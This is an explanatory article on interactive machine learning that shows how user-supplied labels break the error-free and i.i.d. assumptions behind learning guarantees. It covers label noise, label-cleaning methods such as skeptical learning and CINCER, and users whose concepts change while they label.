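# Training data from users in interactive machine learning: the assumptions of error-free, independent and identically distributed examples

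## What a learner assumes about its examples, and what changes when a user supplies them

In interactive machine learning, a person gives a model some input, such as labels on photographs or corrections to a transcript, sees the updated model at once, and gives more input in response. This input serves as training data. Most learning algorithms, and the textbook guarantees for them, assume that every example is labeled correctly and that each is drawn at random, independently of the others, from the same source as the cases the model will later handle. These strong assumptions suit projects in which someone collects the data before training begins. A person who watches the model change and reacts to it tends to break all of them, with results that are sometimes bad and sometimes surprisingly good.

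### A program that sorts photographs

A woman has 20,000 photographs and wants a program to pick out the ones that belong in an album called "family". She could not write a rule for this in terms of pixels, but she can say whether any given photograph belongs. In supervised learning, she gives the program some photographs she has labelled, and a learning algorithm, or learner, searches for a rule that reproduces her labels and also works on the photographs she has not labelled.

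Each photograph together with its answer is an example, and the answer is its label. The target concept is the rule she wants the learner to acquire, which would label every photograph correctly. The target distribution is how often each kind of photograph will occur when the program is in use, including the pictures she takes next year. Perhaps a third will be screenshots and receipts, and a tenth will show her sister's children. A rule's error on new cases is the chance that it gives the wrong answer on a photograph drawn at random from the target distribution. If a rule fails on every underwater photograph and no others, its error is small if she rarely takes such photographs and large if she is a diver who takes many.

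The learner cannot compute this error, because it has access to neither the concept nor the distribution. It can only measure its error on the training examples, which can be very different from its error on new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, describe a rule that memorises the training examples. It repeats the given label for each of them and answers "no" to everything else. The rule makes no mistakes in training, but if half of her photographs are family photographs, it is wrong on about half of the new ones.

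### Where two hundred examples come from

The remedy is to restrict the learner to a set of candidate rules, fixed before it sees any data. Call the set H and the number of rules in it |H|. Suppose that one of the candidates is perfect, and that the learner returns any candidate that makes no mistake on m training examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that if

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the returned rule has an error of at most ε. Here ε is the error she will tolerate and δ is the risk that chance dealt her a misleading set of examples. Take 1,000 candidate rules, 5% error and 95% confidence. Then ln 1,000 is about 6.9 and ln 20 about 3.0, and their sum divided by 0.05 is 198, so she needs about 200 labelled photographs. The size of her collection does not enter into it. A million candidates instead of a thousand would raise the number only to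 337, whereas halving the tolerated error doubles it.

Each assumption is used at a specific step of the proof. A rule is bad if its error exceeds 5%, and the learner fails only if some bad rule makes no mistakes on the 200 examples. For any one bad rule and one example, the chance that the rule agrees with the label is below 95%. This step requires the photograph to be drawn from the target distribution, because a bad rule might be right every time on photographs from elsewhere. It also requires the label to come from the target concept, because otherwise a rule could agree with the label and still be wrong.

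The chance that the bad rule fits all 200 examples is below 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500. Multiplying the chances is valid only if the examples are drawn independently. If the 200 photographs were one long burst of the same birthday cake, a rule that fit the first would almost certainly fit the rest.

There are at most 1,000 bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most 1,000 times as large, about 3.5%. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this step to choosing an archer for a competition based on one trial shot. The more poor archers try out, the more likely it is that one of them gets lucky. Correct labels also ensure that the learner keeps the perfect rule. A single wrong label eliminates that rule and may leave this simple learner with nothing to return.

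The premises about the draws are usually abbreviated as i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each example is drawn at random from one fixed distribution and is unaffected by the other draws. The guarantee is useful only if that distribution is the target distribution.

The existence of a perfect candidate is the easiest premise to give up. The learner can instead look for the best candidate available, provided it has enough examples for training error to be a reasonable estimate of error on new cases. By a bound that Seldin gives, about 2,000 examples are enough to be 95% confident that none of 1,000 rules has a true error more than five percentage points above its training error. That is ten times as many labels as the learner needs when a perfect candidate exists. The bound still assumes i.i.d. examples, and Seldin warns that the guarantees break down without that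 assumption. If the examples are dependent, the training error may approach the true error more slowly than the theorems state, or never reach it. If new cases come from a different distribution, the training error doesn't estimate the error on those cases.

### Train, view, correct

In all of this, the examples arrive in one batch before training starts. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project run in batches. Machine-learning practitioners grouped protein structures into clusters and showed them to biochemists, who objected that two proteins did not belong together or that a cluster was too small. The practitioners then adjusted the parameters and brought a new clustering to the next meeting. Frustrated with this process, they eventually wrote algorithms that let people try many clusterings in one sitting.

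Amershi and colleagues characterise interactive machine learning by updates that are rapid (the model changes immediately in response to the user), focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (no single update changes the model drastically). With such updates, a person who knows nothing about learning algorithms can steer one by trial and error.

Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen are credited with bringing the term into human-computer interaction. Their paper *Interactive machine learning* (2003) proposed a cycle in which users train a classifier, view its classifications and correct them. Ware, Frank and colleagues had already used the phrase in the title of their report *Interactive machine learning* (2000), which was about letting users build classifiers.

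In each cycle, the photograph program shows the user a screen of photographs with its current guess for each. She labels a few, the program retrains, the guesses change, and she looks for what is still wrong. Today's tools for marking out structures in medical and microscope images work in much the same way. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews these tools and distinguishes between corrections that repair the image in front of the user, corrections that train a model for later images, and corrections that do both. If the user drags a misplaced photograph into the right album, she improves the album, but she teaches the learner something only if it retrains on what she did.

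Fails and Olsen came close to arguing that a user in this position doesn't need the classical guarantee at all. In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, a companion paper about their painting program Crayons, they argued that the designer can quickly correct a classifier that is wrong on new data, so the classifier only needs to reflect the intentions the designer has already expressed in examples, not predict them in new situations. They therefore wanted retraining to take one to three seconds. The argument holds only while someone is checking the classifier's output. The woman with the photographs might check 500 of them, but she depends on prediction for the other 19,500.

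### One session, every premise broken

Harvey and Porter (2014), in *User-Driven Sampling Strategies in Image Exploitation*, explain that under the i.i.d. assumption, neither the examples a user has already given nor the learner's current output should, in principle, bias the examples she gives next. This requirement nearly rules out interactive machine learning, which shows her the output so that she will react to it.

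She spends a quarter of an hour labelling, starting with last Christmas, where she marks forty photographs in a row as family. Thirty of them are bursts of the same few moments, so they give the learner much less information than thirty photographs drawn independently would. She skips the screenshots and receipts because labelling them is dull, which leaves a third of her collection unrepresented. Then the program puts some of the neighbours' children in the album, so she looks for more pictures of them and labels a dozen "not family", which makes her choice of examples depend on the learner's output. Halfway through, she decides that the dog is family, after labelling nine pictures of it "not family". She overlooks a cousin at the back of a wedding crowd. She also puts a picture of an empty beach in the album because she remembers who took it, and a rule that uses only pixels could get that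 label right only by luck.

Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, list imprecise and inconsistent users among the basic challenges of the field. They add that the concept a user is teaching may drift, and that people label examples using features the system cannot model. Tegen, Davidsson and Persson observe that work on interactive learning often ignores the uncertainty in human feedback, and that the assumption that the user is always right typically fails in practice.

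### Losing the guarantee and getting a worse model

If the theorem's premises hold, 200 examples are probably enough. When the premises fail, the theorem no longer applies, and the error could be 30% or 1%, so the failure alone doesn't show that her model is bad. Predicting that the model will be worse requires separate evidence about the particular learner and the particular person's habits.

A small example from Dasgupta and Luby (2017), in *Learning from partial correction*, shows how far the outcome can swing in either direction. The learner has to find a cut-off on a line from 0 to 1, above which the answer is always "yes". The true cut-off is 0 and the learner starts with 1. On each round it shows eight random points with its guesses, and an expert corrects one wrong guess, after which the learner moves its cut-off down to the corrected point. Suppose the expert fixes the most glaring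 mistake, the point furthest above the true cut-off. After one round the learner's cut-off is on average 8/9, so it has hardly moved. If the expert fixes the mistake nearest the true cut-off, the average is 1/9. A single random labelled point, the i.i.d. way, would bring it to 1/2. Both experts tell the truth about the same eight points and both violate i.i.d., yet one does far better than random sampling on that round and the other far worse. (The unhelpful expert is the one with the more natural habit.)

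Dasgupta and Luby also show that some guarantee can remain when the standard one is lost. Their theorem covers a learner that shows c items at a time and receives a correction to any one wrong item, even if the expert chooses that item to hinder the learner. The number of rounds needed is of the order of (c/ε) ln(|H|/δ). For 1,000 rules and eight photographs to a screen, their constants give about 6,400 rounds to reach 95% confidence that at most 5% of screens contain any mistake. This is far more than 200, but the standard is much stricter. If the photographs on a screen are independent draws, it amounts to an error of about 0.6% per photograph, for which the ordinary guarantee requires about 1,600 examples. The theorem relaxes only the assumption about how the user chooses what to correct. It still assumes that the program draws the screens at random, the corrections are true, and a perfect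 rule is among the candidates.

Other results relax other assumptions. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) describes work by Dasgupta and Sabato in which the teacher does not always follow the protocol, and the limit on the learner's mistakes depends on how many rounds the teacher gets wrong. Seldin has a chapter on online learning, where the data may be arbitrary and the guarantee concerns regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. This guarantee covers only the rounds that took place, which is less than the user wants, since most of her photographs will never come up in a round.

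Measurements so far do not support a blanket prediction that user-supplied examples produce worse models. Harvey and Porter found lower error with a user's biased choice of examples than with a random one. Sporring reports a comparison using RootPainter, a program that trains image models from users' corrections. Two annotators, both authors of the tool, spent equal time either correcting the model's output or labelling images densely. Measurements on held-out images matched the reference with an R² (1 is a perfect match) of 0.80 after correction and 0.75 after dense labelling. The standard errors were 0.04 and 0.07, so the difference could easily be chance, and Sporring concludes that the study establishes neither superiority nor equivalence.

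The woman with the photographs can check her own model's accuracy with little work. When she has finished training, the program draws 59 photographs at random from those she hasn't labelled, and she labels them carefully without seeing its guesses. If the model gets all 59 right, she can be 95% confident that its error on the unlabelled photographs is below 5%, because a model with a higher error would get them all right less than one time in twenty. This holds no matter how haphazardly she chose the training examples. The test does not cover next year's pictures, which may be of a different kind, and it works only once. Seldin stresses that data do not become a test set just because someone calls them one. If the model gets three of the 59 wrong and she corrects it on those three, they become training examples, and she needs a new random sample to find out whether the correction helped.

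## Error-free labels: which mistakes average out and which do not

The figure of 200 photographs holds only if every label is right, because a single wrong one eliminates the perfect rule. Angluin and Laird (1988) showed in *Learning From Noisy Examples* that a learner tolerates wrong labels much better if it picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, even if no rule fits them all. Whether this works depends more on which labels are wrong than on how many.

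### Four kinds of wrong label

The mildest kind of error is random label noise, where every label has the same chance η, called the flip rate, of being wrong, whatever the photograph shows. If the woman misclicked at random one time in ten, the flip rate would be 0.1.

In class-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the correct label. For example, a user sorting photographs for a family album might almost never include strangers but often fail to spot a relative, so photographs that belong in the album get wrong labels more often than the rest.

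With example-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the photograph. A user is more likely to mislabel her cousin at the back of a wedding crowd than in a portrait. If she mislabels one kind of photograph nearly every time, the error is systematic.

Finally, an adversary may choose the wrong labels, and even the photographs, so as to do the most damage. Few people sabotage their own albums, but the adversary is useful as a worst case, because a guarantee that holds against one also holds against any honest pattern of mistakes at the same rate. (Labels that were right until she changed her mind are a separate problem, since there the target concept itself has moved.)

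### Why random flips leave the ranking of rules alone

Take a rule with a true error of d. It disagrees with a label in two cases: the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability d(1 − η), or the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − d)η. Adding the two gives

observed disagreement = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + (1 − 2η)d.

If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, a perfect rule disagrees with 10% of the labels and a rule with a 5% error disagrees with 14%. The noise multiplies the differences between rules by 1 − 2η, where η is the flip rate. As long as η is below one half, this factor is positive, so a rule with a larger true error still has a larger expected disagreement. At η = 1/2 the differences vanish, and the labels carry no information.

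Smaller differences between rules take more data to detect. A perfect rule fits the labels better than a rule with a 5% error by three percentage points at 20% flips, but by only one point at 40%, which is two photographs out of 200. The two rules give different answers on about ten of the 200. With correct labels, the perfect rule fits all ten. With 40% flips, it fits each with probability 0.6, and there is a 37% chance that it fits no more than five, so that the worse rule ties with it or beats it.

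Chance variation in an average of m labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so a gap half as wide takes four times as many labels to detect. This is why the noise term is squared in Angluin and Laird's bound. The learner succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

If the learner knows only an upper limit on the flip rate η, the bound uses that limit instead. The bound is 1/(1 − 2η)² times its value for error-free labels, which is about 1.6 times at 10% flips, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. For 1,000 rules, 5% error and 95% confidence, the bound is roughly 8,500 examples with no flips, 13,000 at 10%, 24,000 at 20% and 212,000 at 40%.

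The starting figure of 8,500 is far above 200 mainly because the proof gives a loose bound. Angluin and Laird mention Laird's better bound, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Any bound would still rise steeply as η nears one half, because the labels carry less and less information.

The learner does not need to know the flip rate η in advance. A perfect rule disagrees with the labels as often as they are wrong, so the lowest disagreement rate among the rules estimates η. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with a guessed upper bound of 1/4 on η and tests whether some rule's disagreement rate is clearly below it. If none is, the procedure raises the bound to 3/8, then 7/16 and so on, using more examples each time.

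The computation can be harder than the statistics. With 1,000 rules, the program can count how often each one disagrees with the labels. But Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for rules that only list features an example must have, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

### Correcting for lopsided mistakes

Suppose the woman overlooks her relatives in 40% of the family photographs and never makes the opposite mistake. Applying the derivation to each class separately shows that each family photograph a rule misses adds only 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 to its expected number of disagreements with her labels, while each photograph it wrongly admits adds 1. A perfect rule still has the fewest expected disagreements, but if no candidate is perfect, the learner may choose a less accurate rule over a more accurate one. For example, a rule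 whose only errors are missing family photographs that make up 4% of the collection adds 0.8 percentage points of disagreement, while one whose only errors are wrongly admitting 1% of the collection adds 1 point, so the learner picks the first rule even though it makes four times as many errors.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, removed this distortion by changing the loss, which is the penalty that the learner adds up over its examples and tries to make small. Let L be the ordinary loss, ρ the flip rate for the class that the given label names, and ρ′ the flip rate for the other class. The learner uses

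corrected loss = [(1 − ρ′) × L(given label) − ρ × L(opposite label)] / (1 − ρ − ρ′).

Let L be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the woman's case, the penalty for rejecting a photograph labelled "family" is now 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and the penalty for accepting it is about −0.67. For photographs labelled "not family", the penalty is still 0 for rejecting and 1 for accepting.

Suppose she labels ten photographs that really show her family, getting six right and missing four. A rule that rejects all ten has a corrected loss of 6 × 1.67 = 10, the same as its loss with correct labels. A rule that accepts all ten has a corrected loss of −4 on the six and 4 on the others. The total is zero, which is also its loss with correct labels. The corrected loss equals the true loss on average for any pair of flip rates that sum to less than 1.

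The corrected total penalty equals the total with error-free labels only on average, however. The individual penalties are larger than before, so the total varies more by chance and the learner needs more examples. Someone also has to supply the two flip rates. The woman could estimate them by carefully relabelling a random sample, but this catches only the mistakes she notices on a second look. The method also assumes that all examples in a class are equally likely to be mislabelled, which is false if she misses half of the crowd scenes and none of the portraits.

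### Wolves in the dog album

The woman also keeps an album of dogs. About 3% of her photographs show wolves at a wildlife park, but she mistakes them for huskies and files them all under "dogs". The correct rule therefore disagrees with 3% of her labels, while a rule that accepts both dogs and wolves agrees with all of them.

The learner can select the correct rule only if its training data contains no wolves. The chance of that is about 0.2% (0.97^200) after 200 randomly drawn photographs, and negligible after 1,000. More data therefore makes the learner converge on her mistake. If she had made the same number of labeling errors at random, about 13% more examples would have made up for them.

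A more general form of the identity for random flips explains the difference. Let η(x) be the flip rate for photograph x. Each photograph that a rule gets wrong adds 1 − 2η(x) to the rule's expected number of disagreements. This raises the total if η(x) is below one half and lowers it if η(x) is above one half. The wolves have a flip rate of 1, so each wolf that a rule gets wrong lowers its total by one. If no photograph has a flip rate above one half, no rule has a lower expected total than a perfect rule, however much the rates vary. If some photographs have higher flip rates, another rule may have a lower total.

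Label errors may not average out even when fewer than half of the labels are wrong overall. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of case, both of which should be labeled "yes". The first kind makes up 10% of cases and is labeled wrongly 60% of the time. The second makes up 90% and is labeled wrongly 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but a rule that answers "no" to the first kind and "yes" to the second disagrees with only 47.2%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements therefore picks one that is wrong on 10% of cases.

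The woman would not find the wolves by testing her model on 59 freshly labelled photographs either. She would label any wolves among them as dogs, the model would do the same, and it would pass the test. A test like this measures how well the model reproduces her labelling, which is the same as its accuracy only if her test labels are right.

An adversary can keep a learner from identifying the correct rule with a small number of wrong labels. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if an adversary controls a share ε of the examples. Suppose that the adversary supplies 10 of the 200 photographs and that two rules differ on 5.3% of the collection. About ten of the 190 genuine photographs then show which rule is correct. If the adversary's ten are of the same sort but have the opposite labels, the learner has about ten examples for each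 rule and cannot choose between them. A larger sample with the same proportions does not help. If 5% of the labels were instead wrong at random, the learner would need about 23% more data than with error-free labels.

### What ordinary users get wrong

Even widely used research data contains wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong in ten test sets that researchers use to compare models. People who label their own activities on a phone seem to make mistakes much more often.

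In *Fixing Mislabeling by Human Annotators Leveraging Conflict Resolution and Prior Knowledge*, Zeni, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had students report on their own behaviour through a mobile application and checked the answers against all the other information the system had. They found that mistakes were pervasive and that the students differed so much that no single remedy would suit them all.

Zhang, Zeni and colleagues (2022), in *Skeptical Learning*, give figures for an experiment of this kind at the University of Trento. For a week, 72 students received questions every half hour about where they were, what they were doing and who was with them. They answered 17,207 of 27,111. The researchers worked out where the students had really been from maps of university buildings, from the places where their phones spent the night and, for 32 students, from Google's movement data. Only 21.6% of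 the students had at most a tenth of their labels wrong. Another 51.4% had between 10% and 25% wrong, and 27.0% had more than that. (These percentages cannot refer to all 72 students. They match 8, 19 and 10 students out of 37.)

Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the location data. The phones' locations were accurate to about 108 metres on average, so a student in a café opposite the library could count as mistaken even with a correct label. Labels can also be vague without being false. Peebles, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Community-Guided Learning*, note that phone users may write "dinner" both for eating at home and for eating in a restaurant, and may give two different labels to the same situation.

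Still, the students' mistakes were clearly not random. The least reliable students tended to answer "Home" or "University" wherever they were, and a model trained on their labels as if they were correct almost lost the ability to recognise travel. The noise was therefore class-dependent at best. If a student on a bus answers "University" more than half the time, the learner will label bus journeys "University", just as the woman's program mislabels wolves.

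The error rate also changes with the working conditions. Beck found that people marking statements as hateful or offensive became slightly less likely to apply either label as the task went on, so the flip rate can depend on when in a session a person reaches an example. Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2023), in *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, gave 18 volunteers four seconds at a time to label pictures of cats and dogs, with one, three, six or nine pictures on the screen. Cats and dogs are easy to tell apart, but the labels got worse as the number of pictures increased. With up to three pictures, models trained on the volunteers' labels did about as well as models trained on perfect labels. With six, perfect labels gave a clear advantage early on.

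That experiment's design had a second source of error. Once the model had enough data, the program filled in the model's guess for each picture and stored any guess the volunteer left unchanged as the volunteer's own label. When a volunteer ran out of time, the model's mistakes entered its training data as human labels. These errors are neither random nor independent of the model, because they occur only on pictures it already gets wrong.

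Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, found five features that earlier systems commonly displayed with their questions: the program's uncertainty, the amount of context, the level of detail in that context, the predicted answer, and a request for feedback from the user. They ran two studies of how accurately people answered a program's classification questions, and proposed that some combination of these features maximises accuracy. Showing the predicted answer saves effort when it is right, but the trial with cats and dogs suggests that it needs care when people are in a hurry, because a wrong prediction becomes the label unless somebody objects in time.

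Feedback from the model can also make people better labellers. Amershi and colleagues describe students who used a program called Wekinator to train musical instruments controlled by gestures. By hearing the model's output, the students learned to recognise noise in their examples and to give clearer ones. A professional cellist training a gesture recogniser discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had thought. In both cases people could hear their mistakes, but someone who cannot tell a wolf from a husky would not notice that they had mislabelled one.

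### Asking about a doubtful label again

Loss correction leaves the wrong labels where they are. Skeptical learning tries to repair them, by having the program challenge a label that conflicts with a confident prediction. The version by Zhang and colleagues works as follows:

1. At first the program accepts every label and trains on it. It also keeps a running record of how often its own guesses for each class have matched the labels.
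2. Once it is confident enough, it compares each new label with its guess. Two labels are compatible if one includes the other, as "in a vehicle" includes "by bus", and the program then accepts the answer.
3. If the labels conflict, the program multiplies its record for the predicted class by the classifier's score for that prediction. It challenges the user if the result exceeds a set fraction of its confidence in her, which starts at 1 and depends on how her earlier answers held up.
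4. It takes her second answer as correct, retrains, and updates its confidence in her and in itself.
5. Later it stops asking about everything and asks only when its confidence in a prediction is low.

In the experiment the fraction was 0.2, so the program could challenge a user with a clean record on fairly modest evidence.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on data already collected from the students. For students who got more than 25% of labels wrong, it raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses) by as much as 0.20 over a program that never challenged anyone. The gain was slight for the most reliable students. The method issued 13% to 23% as many challenges as a program that questioned every label would have.

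Discarding the conflicting examples gave the worst results for every group of students. This makes sense because the examples that conflict with a half-trained model include many of those that would improve it most.

These gains depend on the generous assumption that students always tell the truth when challenged. The researchers could not go back to the students, so they simulated the second answers and made them all truthful.

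### Old mistakes behind new challenges

A program that checks only new labels never revisits the early ones, which it accepted without checking. Suppose a user accidentally marked an early photograph of her niece "not family". When she labels a new photograph of the niece correctly, the program may flag the new label because of the earlier mistake. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) introduces CINCER, a method that would show her both photographs.

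For each new label, CINCER computes a margin:

margin = P(predicted label) − P(the user's label),

where P is the probability that the model assigns. If the model gives "not family" 70% and "family" 30%, the margin is 0.4. In the experiments any margin of 0.2 or more triggered a question. CINCER then looks for a counter-example, the old training example that does most to support the model's prediction. Ideally this is the example whose removal would most increase the probability of the label that the user has just given.

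CINCER estimates which old example conflicts most with the new one, because measuring this directly would mean retraining the model once for every old example, which is too slow while a person waits. Each example pushes the model's parameters in some direction during training, and CINCER picks the old example that pushes most strongly against the new one, after adjusting for how sensitive the model's predictions are to each parameter. It considers only old examples whose label matches the model's prediction for the new one, so that the user can see why the program chose the example it shows her. She may then change the new label, the old one or both.

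Teso and colleagues randomly flipped 20% of the labels in five standard data sets, on subjects from handwritten digits to breast cancer. CINCER cleaned 33% to 80% more examples than versions that asked only about new labels or deleted the suspect old ones. It found about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the other methods, and only about 5% of its questions were about two labels that were both already correct. About a third of the labels it repaired were old.

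The experiments tested cleaning on randomly flipped labels, which a learner can overcome without cleaning if it has enough data. A user may not provide enough data in a short session, so cleaning can still help. Teso and colleagues leave systematic noise to future work, and suggest that handling it would require the program to question whole groups of old examples at once.

Consistent mistakes are harder to detect. If a woman labels every wolf "dog", the model learns to predict "dog" for wolves. When she gives a new wolf the same label, it matches the prediction, so the margin is zero and neither CINCER nor the simpler version would ask her about it. Both methods look for labels that are inconsistent with the others, and hers are consistent. To find the error, the program would need information from another source, such as a second person or a reference collection of wolf photographs.

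### When a confident learner challenges a correct label

A challenge can also do harm, because a program that is confident but wrong may lead the user to change a right answer. In the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, the program treats the user's second answer as the truth. If she wrongly gives in, its confidence in itself rises and its confidence in her falls, which makes it readier to challenge her again.

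Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (2025), in *Help the machine to help you*, report that the early version of skeptical learning, which used random forests, tended to be overconfident and could keep contradicting users no matter how reliable they had been. They used a later version built on Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples, so it is less likely to challenge a user's label in an unfamiliar situation. It gives less protection against mistaken challenges near a cluster of old wrong labels, because the model has many examples there and its uncertainty is low.

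They also tested the method with real people. Of the 77 students who installed the application, 58 supplied data and answers. For three weeks, the application asked them every half hour where they were. In the second and third weeks, it also sent them that day's suspicious labels at seven each evening. For each label, it showed the model's guess and asked whether it was correct. Students who said no then chose a location again.

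On most days the students left more than half of the challenges unanswered. When they did answer, they kept their original label about 60% of the time, accepted the model's label 25% of the time, and chose a third label about 15% of the time. On average, the resulting models were no more accurate than models trained without challenges.

Bontempelli and colleagues suggest that these students were already fairly consistent, since the study was short and asked only about location, and that missing sensor data weakened the models. They add that the challenges may have annoyed people into rejecting the model's label every time. The result is a reason not to expect the simulated gain of 0.20 in ordinary use, but it comes from a small group in one university department, and the method might still help with careless users or in longer studies.

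The 25% who accepted the model's guess are harder to interpret. Suppose that 40 of 100 challenged labels were wrong, and that people accept the model's guess a quarter of the time whether or not their own label was right. They then replace 10 wrong labels and 15 correct ones. Even if the model was right about all 10, the data ends up with five more errors. Challenges help here only if people accept the guess more readily when their own label is wrong. It is not obvious that they do when asked at seven in the evening where they were at half past ten that morning.

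Location data could show whether a student's label was right, because it records where the student was regardless of what the student said. But Bontempelli and colleagues scored their models against the students' own labels, so if a model's prediction led a student to replace a right label with a wrong one, that would have counted as a success.

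## A fixed concept: users who change their minds while labelling

Only the woman who owns the photographs can decide whether a dog belongs in the "family" album, because there is no outside record to check her answer against. She labelled the dog "not family" nine times before changing her mind, and those labels were right when she gave them.

The guarantee for the 200 photographs assumes that all the labels follow a single target concept. Once the user changes her mind, her labels describe two concepts, and no rule that treats every picture of the dog alike can fit them all. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will keep excluding the dog until the new labels outnumber the old ones, so she has to mark ten more pictures of it "family". The more pictures of the dog she labelled before changing her mind, the more new labels she needs, so if she had labelled ninety, she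 would need ninety-one.

### Errors, changes of mind and changes in the world

A label is an error if it is wrong by the standard the user held when she gave it. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, introduced the term concept evolution for a change in the standard itself, when a person's idea of the category shifts. In drift, the standard stays put and the world changes. If the woman's sister marries, the new husband becomes family under the same rule the woman has used all along. (Usage varies: Dudley and Kristensson apply "concept drift" to the effect that Kulesza and colleagues call evolution.)

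Errors, changes of mind and drift need different remedies. After an error, the user should correct that label. After a change of mind, she should revise every old label that the new standard affects, even those she gave carefully. After drift, the old labels may still be right about the old cases, but she needs examples of the new ones.

In some cases, it is hard to tell whether a user's concept has changed or her earlier label was an error. Dudley and Kristensson mention that a user's idea of a "scenic" image can change as she sees more images. Suppose she accepts a picture of a field, then sees fifty mountain landscapes and would now reject the field. If she used to mean "pleasant to look at" and has become more demanding, her concept has changed. If she meant "among the best tenth of this collection" from the start, the first label was an error, because she had not yet seen the rest of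 the collection. Her clicks are the same in both cases, and she may not know which she meant.

They also point out that a person's hundredth performance of a gesture may be much less expressive than the first. If the gesture is a wave, all hundred labels are correct and her idea of a wave hasn't changed. By the definitions above this is drift, although what changed is her own movement. Deleting the early, energetic examples makes sense if she will use the recogniser when tired, but not if she will use it on stage.

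A third case comes from self-driving cars. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, by Lin, Pathak and colleagues, describes benchmarks that split "school bus" from an earlier "vehicle" class as the cars start operating in new cities. Here the world and the labelling standard change together. An old label of "vehicle" on a school bus is still true but too coarse, so deleting it would discard good information, and keeping it unchanged would teach the learner nothing about school buses.

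### The same 200 pages, four weeks apart

Kulesza and colleagues measured how much people's labels change, and Amershi (2016), one of the co-authors, gives the figures in the talk *Better Machine Learning Through Data*. Nine machine-learning experts, who knew well how inconsistent labels affect a model, labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, 81.7% of a person's labels were the same both times, and about 37 pages got a different label.

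That percentage alone doesn't show that anyone's concept changed. An expert with a fixed standard would also contradict herself on 18% of pages if she mislabelled a random 10% of them in each session (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

The direction of the changes is better evidence. Suppose an expert says "yes" to a page with probability p in either session. The chance of "yes" and then "no" is p(1 − p), and the chance of "no" and then "yes" is the same. This holds for every page, easy or hard, so mistakes made at a constant rate should produce about as many changes one way as the other. With two possible labels and 37 changed pages, a split as uneven as 25 to 12 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A test of this kind found significant changes for six of the nine experts.

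Six out of nine is still only a rough count of the experts who changed their minds. A lopsided result shows that something differed between the sessions, but that might have been the expert's care or patience. Beck's annotators, who became less likely to call statements hateful as they went on, could produce the same pattern without changing their view of what is hateful. The test can also miss a real change. If an expert added ten pages to a category and removed ten others, the two changes would balance and the test would not detect them.

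### Putting off the decision

An ordinary labelling tool offers two labels, such as "cat" and "not cat". A user who sees a picture of a lion has to choose one at once. If she changes her mind at the fifth lion, she has to remember the first four and find them again to relabel them.

Kulesza and colleagues propose structured labelling, which lets a user make groups within the piles and tag them. She might put lions in one group and posters of cats in another. She can move, merge or split groups at any time, so she can file a lion without firmly committing to a label. Once she decides how to label lions, she moves the whole group, which relabels them all together. An assisted version of the tool also recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items to help her decide.

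In the experiments that Amershi summarises, people revised their labels significantly more often with structured labelling, labelled more consistently, and preferred it to the traditional tool. The extra revision is probably part of how the method works, since a user whose standard has changed can only become consistent by going back over her old decisions. It would be a bad sign if the original labels had been right. Consistent labels can still be wrong, as they would be from the woman who mistakes wolves for huskies.

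Dudley and Kristensson describe a method by Tsandilas and colleagues that takes postponement further, letting people make marks with gestures and attach a meaning to them later. They suggest it for users whose concept is still changing, who would not have to define their terms until the concept had settled.

Waiting is harder when the items don't exist yet. Developers who build on a language model often have to grade its outputs, and they may want to write down their criteria before they start. Shreya Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people needed criteria to grade outputs but worked out those criteria by grading, and that some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, which is evolution in the terms used above. Their study was qualitative, so it shows that the effect occurs but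 doesn't measure its size. Criteria drift is a problem for anyone who tunes an automatic grader to agree with a first batch of human grades, because the people who gave those grades may no longer stand by them.

### Musicians who changed the target

In these cases the examples changed people's minds, but the model can also do so. *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011) studied people using Wekinator, a program for building gesture-controlled instruments: seven composers over ten weekly meetings, 21 students doing a course assignment, and a professional cellist with sensors in her bow.

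Twelve of the students changed their minds about which gestures to use, either because their first attempts failed or because they liked the model's unexpected response to a new gesture. Two other students and most of the composers had no fixed set of gestures. They trained a model on a few examples, moved around to hear what it did, and kept what sounded good. After a classifier learned to tell three bowing speeds apart, the cellist tried for five.

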